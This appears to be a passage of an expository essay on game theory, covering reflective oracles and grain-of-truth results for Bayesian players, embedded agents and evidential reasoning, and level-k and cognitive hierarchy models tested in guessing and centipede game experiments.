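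A query has three parts: a program T, which may toss coins and consult the oracle, an input x, and a number p between 0 and 1. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. If T always outputs either 0 or 1, the oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

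The last rule deals with programs that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite answer either way would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below one half, this probability is above one half, so the oracle should always answer yes. If q is above one half, the oracle should always answer no. Both cases contradict the assumed value of q, so q must be exactly ½.

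The proof that one set of answers can be consistent for all programs at once uses a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces. Each point in the space consists of two infinite tables, one with the probability of a yes for every query and one with the output probabilities of every program. We derive new output probabilities from these tables by running each program for one step and using the old tables for whatever happens next. The new answers are those that the old output probabilities require, and any answer is allowed when the relevant output probability equals the query's threshold.

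A fixed point of this procedure is a reflective oracle. The space is compact and convex, and the random answers make the set of permitted new tables convex too. If the oracle had to answer a definite yes or no, the procedure would have no fixed point because of the self-refuting program, just as Holmes and Moriarty had none when each had to choose one station.

Holmes and Moriarty can play their game this way. Each writes a program that reads the other's program and compares the expected payoffs of going to Dover and Canterbury, u and v, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each program then constructs a second program that outputs 1 with probability ½(1 + u − v), asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half, and chooses Dover if the answer is yes. Neither man has to simulate the other, so there is no regress. Definite answers would restart the old cycle, so the oracle has to randomize.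 The only consistent oracle answers yes to Moriarty with probability 3/5 and to Holmes with probability 2/5, which are the equilibrium probabilities.

### What the oracle makes possible in a known game

Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can compute. This class solves the grain of truth problem.

The strategies are easy to list because every program yields one. A program that sometimes runs forever doesn't define a strategy by itself, but the oracle assigns the missing probability to some action.

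The class also contains a mixture that gives positive weight to every member of the class. A player can find the probability that a listed strategy gives to an action by asking the oracle whether that probability is above one half, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above a quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1024.

The class also contains best replies to this mixture. A player can calculate expected payoffs as precisely as necessary but can't always tell whether two are exactly equal, so the oracle makes the comparison, as it did for Holmes.

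If the players use best replies to the mixture, each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others' strategies. Wyeth and colleagues can then apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to any infinitely repeated game with computable payoffs. In matching pennies between players who care mostly about immediate payoffs, play approaches even odds for heads and tails, even without an instruction to randomise.

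This doesn't contradict Nachbar's result, because the class violates purity. It includes a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the t-th program on the list and plays the opposite of the action that program is more likely to take. Every deterministic strategy appears somewhere on the list, and the action it picks in the corresponding round has probability zero under the oracle-querying strategy.

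Wyeth and colleagues' answer to Foster and Young is less satisfying. They correctly reply that their class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as changes to the payoffs. But a continuous distribution gives all the computable payoffs together a probability of zero, so almost every game that Foster and Young consider lies outside the newer theorem. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle's influence on unfinished programs can make two actions exactly equal in value. Ordinary learning wouldn't produce such exact ties, so they depend on the oracle.

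All the players must also use the same oracle. Suppose Ann and Bob play the coordination game by querying an oracle for a best reply to each other's programs. One reflective oracle leads them to up and left, while another, equally consistent, leads them to down and right. If they use different oracles, they may miscoordinate. A shared oracle thus selects one equilibrium among several, as a convention does. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit people who share a culture.

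### Unknown games and the 2016 version

Players may also not know what game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues let them start without even knowing that other players exist. Each player considers every environment that a program with access to the oracle could produce, and the other players are part of that environment.

A grain of truth is no longer enough, because a Bayesian player who fears that an untried action will do permanent harm may never try it, and so never discover that it was safe. The players therefore use *Thompson sampling*. Each player draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best reply then approaches 1, for any ε above zero.

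This compares the player only with what is still achievable after what has happened so far, so someone whose experiments have caused a permanent loss can count as playing almost perfectly afterwards.

The strategies in this theorem are *limit-computable*. A program can produce a sequence of approximations that approaches the right answer, but it can't determine how close they are. Leike and colleagues compare this to an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. To approximate an oracle, their program goes through tables of answers to the first k queries, with probabilities in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps, discards any table that the results contradict, and increases k. For k = 10 there are already more than 10³⁰ tables. Nobody could play a game this way, but the strategies are not entirely beyond computation.

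A reflective oracle can't be used to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, because its random answers provide too little information.

The 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues already included the limit-computable oracle and the theorem about unknown games. The new version by Wyeth and colleagues, which Leike and Taylor also worked on, corrects or completes it in several ways. In 2016, Leike and colleagues suggested that reflective oracles could satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but they neither proved this nor constructed the necessary class of strategies. They also claimed that the players must know that the others are Bayesian, which the new proof doesn't require. Their oracle handled only programs with two possible outputs, while the new one handles any finite number and can keep one player's actions separate from another's. Wyeth and colleagues also state explicitly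 that Thompson sampling needs a prior whose weights add up to 1, since otherwise a player might fail to draw any environment.

### When a player's own choice is evidence

Even players who share an oracle predict only the rest of the world and treat their own next move as a choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes players who also predict their own moves. These *embedded* agents have beliefs about whole universes that contain themselves, so a player's own choice can be evidence about what similar players will do.

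The difference shows in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, and every solution in the earlier sections requires both copies to defect. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes, a strictly dominated choice is never a best reply only if a player's beliefs about the others don't depend on the player's own choice. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will choose the same as she does with probability s, whichever she chooses. With the payoffs given earlier, she expects

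3s from cooperating, and s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 3s from defecting.

She should cooperate if s is above two thirds. With an exact copy, s is 1, and she compares 3 with 1.

Philosophers call this way of choosing *evidential decision theory*. Its rival, *causal decision theory*, considers only what a choice causes. A causal theorist would object that Ann's choice doesn't affect Bob's, so whatever he does, she gets 1 more by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for embedded agents. They argue that similarities between agents are real features of the world, which can arise from such things as AI systems sharing a base model or organisms sharing genes. They also argue that predictions are more accurate when they account for these similarities.

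They replace Nash equilibrium with two new concepts. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's own beliefs about the universe, including how the player's choices are connected with those of others. An *embedded equilibrium* takes account of the true similarities between players. They extend the work on reflective oracles to obtain a grain of truth, under which embedded agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria.

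Their agents also start with a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with two similar players has a shorter description than one with two unrelated players, so the agents expect some similarity before seeing anyone move.

The guarantee is weaker than it would be for an embedded equilibrium. If Ann always cooperates because she thinks Bob would respond to a defection by defecting, she never sees what he would actually do. Her belief may be false, and more rounds of cooperation won't correct it.

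## How many steps of reasoning people take

Morgenstern saw no easy way to build a theory on players who, like Conan Doyle's Moriarty, stop thinking too soon. In the 1990s, economists began to build one by assuming that people take a small whole number of steps of reasoning and estimating the number from choices in experiments.

### Levels of reasoning

A *level-k* model starts with a level-0 player, who doesn't think about the others and is usually assumed to choose at random. A level-1 player makes a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes a best reply to level 1, and so on. Every chain of reasoning ends at level 0, so there is no infinite regress. The model doesn't need any actual player to be at level 0, as long as level-1 players believe that the others are.

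Every player above level 0 is rational but believes that all the others reason exactly one step less, and these beliefs can't all be correct.

In a *cognitive hierarchy*, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong introduced in 2004, a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The player has the relative sizes of these groups right but overlooks anyone who thinks as far or further. The share of people at level k usually follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

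f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k ÷ k!

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, estimated τ at 1.25 from a small pilot experiment. At that value, 29% of people would be at level 0, 36% at level 1, 22% at level 2 and 9% at level 3.

Suppose a large group plays a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Level-0 players choose at random, so their numbers average 50, and a level-1 player names two thirds of that, or 33.3. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.25, a level-2 player thinks that 4/9 of the others are at level 0 and 5/9 are at level 1. The level-2 player therefore expects an average of 40.7 and names 27.2.

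| Steps | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess | Highest number left by elimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 27.2 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 24.8 | 29.6 |

The last column comes from removing weakly dominated strategies. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so no higher number is worth naming. If nobody names a number above 66.7, the limit falls to 44.4. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit towards 0, the only Nash equilibrium.

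Elimination gives only an upper limit on guesses in each round, but it doesn't require a guess about what an unthinking person would do. Each further round requires players to assume that the others reason further too, whereas a level-3 player is sure that nobody else gets past level 2. The same choice can therefore look more or less sophisticated depending on the method. For example, a guess of 22.2 is level 2 but survives three rounds of elimination.

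### Guessing games

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this experiment with 166 people in ten sessions. Each group of 15 to 18 played four rounds, and the winner of each round got 20 German marks, or about $13. The target was half of the average in three sessions, two thirds of the average in four, and four thirds of the average in the other three.

In the first round, guesses averaged 27 when the target was half the average and 37 when it was two thirds. Nobody in these sessions chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. Almost half the guesses were close to the numbers reached by one or two steps of reasoning from 50. Across all the sessions, only 6 to 10% of guesses were at three or more steps.

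The different targets helped Nagel check where people's reasoning started. With a target of half the average, steps down from 50 and steps down from 100 both pass through 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. With two thirds, the two sequences differ, and Nagel concluded that 100 was an implausible starting point for most people. With four thirds, no number is dominated, so eliminating dominated guesses rules nothing out. Steps from 50 still predict guesses near 67 and 89, and Nagel found significantly more guesses around the predicted steps than between them.

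These guesses don't measure how far people are able to reason. When the target was two thirds of the average, the best guess was about 25, so anyone who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost. A player who could follow the argument all the way but expected the others to stop early would have guessed about the same as a level-2 player.

In later rounds, the guesses moved towards the equilibrium. By the fourth round, more than half the guesses in sessions with a target of half the average were below 1. But if people started their reasoning each round from the previous round's average, most were still taking no more than about two steps. Nagel found that simple trial and error explained the changes better. In about 73% of cases, people whose last guess had been too high went lower relative to the previous average, and those whose guess had been too low went higher. A group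 can therefore approach an equilibrium without anyone reasoning their way to it.

Skill at chess does not seem to help much either. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* describes a game in which players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. The average guess was 32.2, and the 28 Grandmasters averaged 33.0. (The term "beauty contest" comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to newspaper readers trying to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.) Players rated 200 points higher, a large difference in strength, guessed only about one lower.

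### Taking and passing for money

Level-k reasoning also gives a reason to pass in the four-move game. Suppose a level-0 player takes or passes with equal probability at each turn, and players toss a coin when two actions are equally good.

| Level | Ann's plan | Bob's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pass, then toss a coin at move 3 | Pass, then take at move 4 |
| 2 | Pass, then take at move 3 | Pass, then take at move 4 |
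| 3 | Pass, then take at move 3 | Take at move 2 |
| 4 | Take at move 1 | Take at move 2 |

Ann takes at once only if she reaches level 4. If most people stop at level 1 or 2, we should expect a lot of passing, and games with more possible moves should go on longer before someone takes.

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first centipede experiment. According to Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), their 138 subjects were students at Caltech and Pasadena City College. In the basic version, the first player could take 40 cents and leave the second player 10 cents, or pass. Each pass doubled both amounts. If nobody took the money in four moves, the first player got $6.40 and the second got $1.60. Subjects met a new opponent in each game, so they couldn't build a reputation.

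The first player took on the first move in 7% of the four-move games, 1% of the six-move games and 15% of the games with higher stakes, according to EconPort, a teaching site on experimental economics. Only one of the 138 subjects took at every opportunity. Nine passed even on the last turn of a game, when taking would have doubled their money. Later games tended to end sooner, as people who had lost out by passing became quicker to take.

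Passing early doesn't require much optimism with these payoffs. If q is the chance that the other player will pass next, the first player can expect

20(1 − q) + 160q = 20 + 140q cents

from passing now and taking at the next turn. That is more than 40 cents if q is above 1/7. Because the amounts keep doubling, the threshold is 1/7 at every move except the last. A selfish person who reasons perfectly should therefore pass if even one opponent in six would do so.

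In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) explain early passing by players' belief that there is a small chance the opponent is an altruist, who prefers to pass for the other player's benefit. This belief gives selfish players a reason to pass early too, but they become more likely to take as the pot grows.

Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tested this in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (1996) by keeping the total amount of money fixed. The two pots began equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger. Taking at once was both the selfish and the fair choice, so nobody had a reason to pass out of kindness. Over half the games still went beyond the first move, although they ended sooner than before.

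Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey proposed *quantal response* instead. In this model, people choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them little, and everyone allows for the others' mistakes. According to Engineering & Science, the model fitted both experiments. Passing therefore doesn't require altruism, though the people who passed at the last move of the original game may still have been generous.

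### Two experiments with chess players

Chess players are used to thinking several moves ahead, so they seem a good test of whether people pass because their reasoning is limited. Two research teams tested them and got opposite results. Both used a six-move game in which the first player could take $4 and leave the other player $1, and the amounts doubled with every pass, up to $256 and $64.

In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69% of chess players ended the centipede game on the first move, compared with 7.5% of students. All 26 Grandmasters who moved first did so, as did 22 of the 29 International Masters, who hold the next title down. Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population* (2020) works through the data, which cover 211 games at three tournaments.

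In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) recruited 206 chess players at two American tournaments and closely followed the earlier field design. Only 3.9% of first movers took the money on their first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did. Of the 19 players who reached the last move, 7 passed, which cost each of them $64.

Levitt and colleagues also measured backward induction separately. In their *race to 100*, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who reaches 90 can force a win, as can one who reaches 80, 70, and so on back to 10, so the second player can force a win from the start. Players have no reason to be generous, since one player's gain is the other's loss, and the winning plan works whatever the opponent believes.

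In 57% of these races, a player reached 10 and made no mistakes afterwards. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals were 1, 12, 23 and so on. Even experts had trouble applying the method to these slightly less convenient numbers, and players solved only 13% of races at the first opportunity.

Of the fifteen players who made no mistakes in either version of the race, ten moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. They evidently knew how to reason backwards, so an inability to do so can't explain their choice. One Grandmaster said of his unseen opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue."

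In this group, first movers who passed earned an average of $44.85, compared with $4 for taking. At each later move, more than a third of players passed, well above the one in seven needed to make passing worthwhile. The players may therefore have predicted one another correctly.

It is less clear why the other chess players took at once. Levitt and colleagues matched people with the same partner for three games, but nobody knew this in advance. Even when the centipede game came first, only 1.9% of first movers took. Levitt and colleagues suggest that chess players are used to cooperating, for instance by agreeing on draws or sharing prize money. That might explain the passing in their sample, but players at other tournaments presumably make such deals too.

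Palacios-Huerta and Volij attribute chess players' decisions to take to their confidence in one another's rationality. They also found that students played closer to the equilibrium against chess players, which suggests that expectations about the opponent matter. But their data don't show that taking was more profitable than passing. International and Federation Masters passed on the first move in 11 games. Their opponents took immediately in eight, leaving the masters $2, and passed in three, after which the masters took $16. The masters earned an average of $5.82, more than the $4 they had declined. Eleven games are too few to establish which choice was more profitable, but a player could have had good reason to pass even at these tournaments.

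### Rationality and belief in rationality

In the guessing and centipede games, a choice can reflect both a player's own reasoning and the player's opinion of the others' reasoning. *Ring games* separate the two more cleanly. Suppose Ann's payoff depends on her own choice and Bob's, Bob's depends on his own and Carl's, and Carl's depends on his own and Ann's. Everyone plays two versions of the game, which differ only in Carl's payoffs. Whatever Ann does, Carl's best choice is red in one version and blue in the other.

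- Carl needs only to be rational to switch colours between the versions.
- Bob's own payoffs haven't changed. He has a reason to switch only if he believes that Carl is rational.
- Ann has a reason to switch only if she believes that Bob is rational and that he believes Carl is rational.

A longer ring tests higher orders of belief in the same way. The experimenter doesn't have to guess what a level-0 player would do, but does have to assume that people won't respond to payoff changes that are too many steps away for them to consider.

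In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) used ring games to estimate each subject's order of rationality. She found that 93% of subjects were rational, 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% also held second-order beliefs in rationality, and 22% held third-order beliefs or higher. So another 22% were rational but did not believe that others were.

Ann's argument for taking at once in the four-move game requires her to believe that Bob believes that she believes he is rational, which is a third-order belief. By Kneeland's estimate, about a fifth of people could meet this condition, roughly three times the share who took at once in McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move games. Limited belief in rationality could therefore explain much of the passing, but perhaps not all of it.

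This comparison is only rough, because a person's order of rationality may not carry over from one game to another. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warned that the choice of game can distort the measurement, and designed a new class of ring games to reduce the problem. Kneeland's percentages don't show why people stop at a given step. Someone may find the next step too hard, or may find it easy but doubt that others will take it.

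People may also depart from equilibrium because they misjudge what others believe. Calford and Chakraborty (2022), in *Higher-order beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, studied a four-player sequential game. Fewer than 5% of plays followed the subgame-perfect equilibrium, although separate tests showed that most subjects were self-interested, had high orders of rationality and predicted others' preferences accurately. Calford and Chakraborty attribute this to a mismatch between what subjects believed about others and what they thought others believed. For example, a subject could be right about the other players but wrongly assume that they didn't share that view.

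### Learning someone's level during play

In a sequential game, each move can reveal something about how far a player thinks. Lin and Palfrey's *dynamic cognitive hierarchy* lets players update their beliefs about one another's levels as they go. With τ = 1.25, a level-2 Bob starts the four-move game thinking that Ann is at level 0 with probability 4/9 and at level 1 with probability 5/9. A level-0 Ann passes half the time, and a level-1 Ann always passes. If she passes, Bayes' rule raises the probability of level 1 to

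(5/9) ÷ (5/9 + ½ × 4/9) = 5/7.

A level-1 Bob is certain that Ann is at level 0, so he learns nothing about her level. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) extends the model to games with private information, where even a level-1 Bob may learn something about what Ann knows.

In the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, no move can completely surprise a player, because a level-0 opponent might do anything. In the ordinary level-k model, a level-5 Bob is certain that Ann is at level 4 and will take at once. If she passes, he needs a rule for revising his belief. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) proposes *strong level-k thinking*, in which he assigns her the highest level below his own that fits what she has done. Here that is level 3, so he expects her to take at move 3 and takes before she can. This is the best-rationalization principle with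 a limit on how sophisticated he can think she is. The paper suggests that the dynamic cognitive hierarchy leaves less room for forward induction, because its players always keep some weight on lower levels.

Hu and colleagues tested the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model's prediction that people in a centipede game will wait longer to take if they choose in advance when to do so than if they decide one turn at a time. In a six-move game, a level-0 player who decides turn by turn takes at the first turn with probability one half. If players must instead choose in advance between taking at their first, second or third turn and never taking, a level-0 player picks the first turn with probability only one quarter. Higher-level players expect this and wait longer too. Standard game theory predicts that players will take at once under either method.

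In one experiment, 192 people at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, played six centipede games in three ways: turn by turn, by choosing one of four options, and by filling in a complete plan for all three of their turns. The complete plan should give the same results as turn-by-turn play, because a level-0 player who fills it in at random still takes at each turn half the time. On average, play ended at move 3.86 turn by turn, 4.00 with the four options and 3.86 with the complete plan, counting games in which nobody took as ending at move 7.

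The difference was in the predicted direction and statistically significant, but it was only about a seventh of a move. Hu and colleagues had also chosen three games in which the model predicted a large effect and three in which it predicted a small one, and the effect was no larger in the first three. The model fitted better once they combined it with quantal response, so limited steps of reasoning explain only part of how people play these games.
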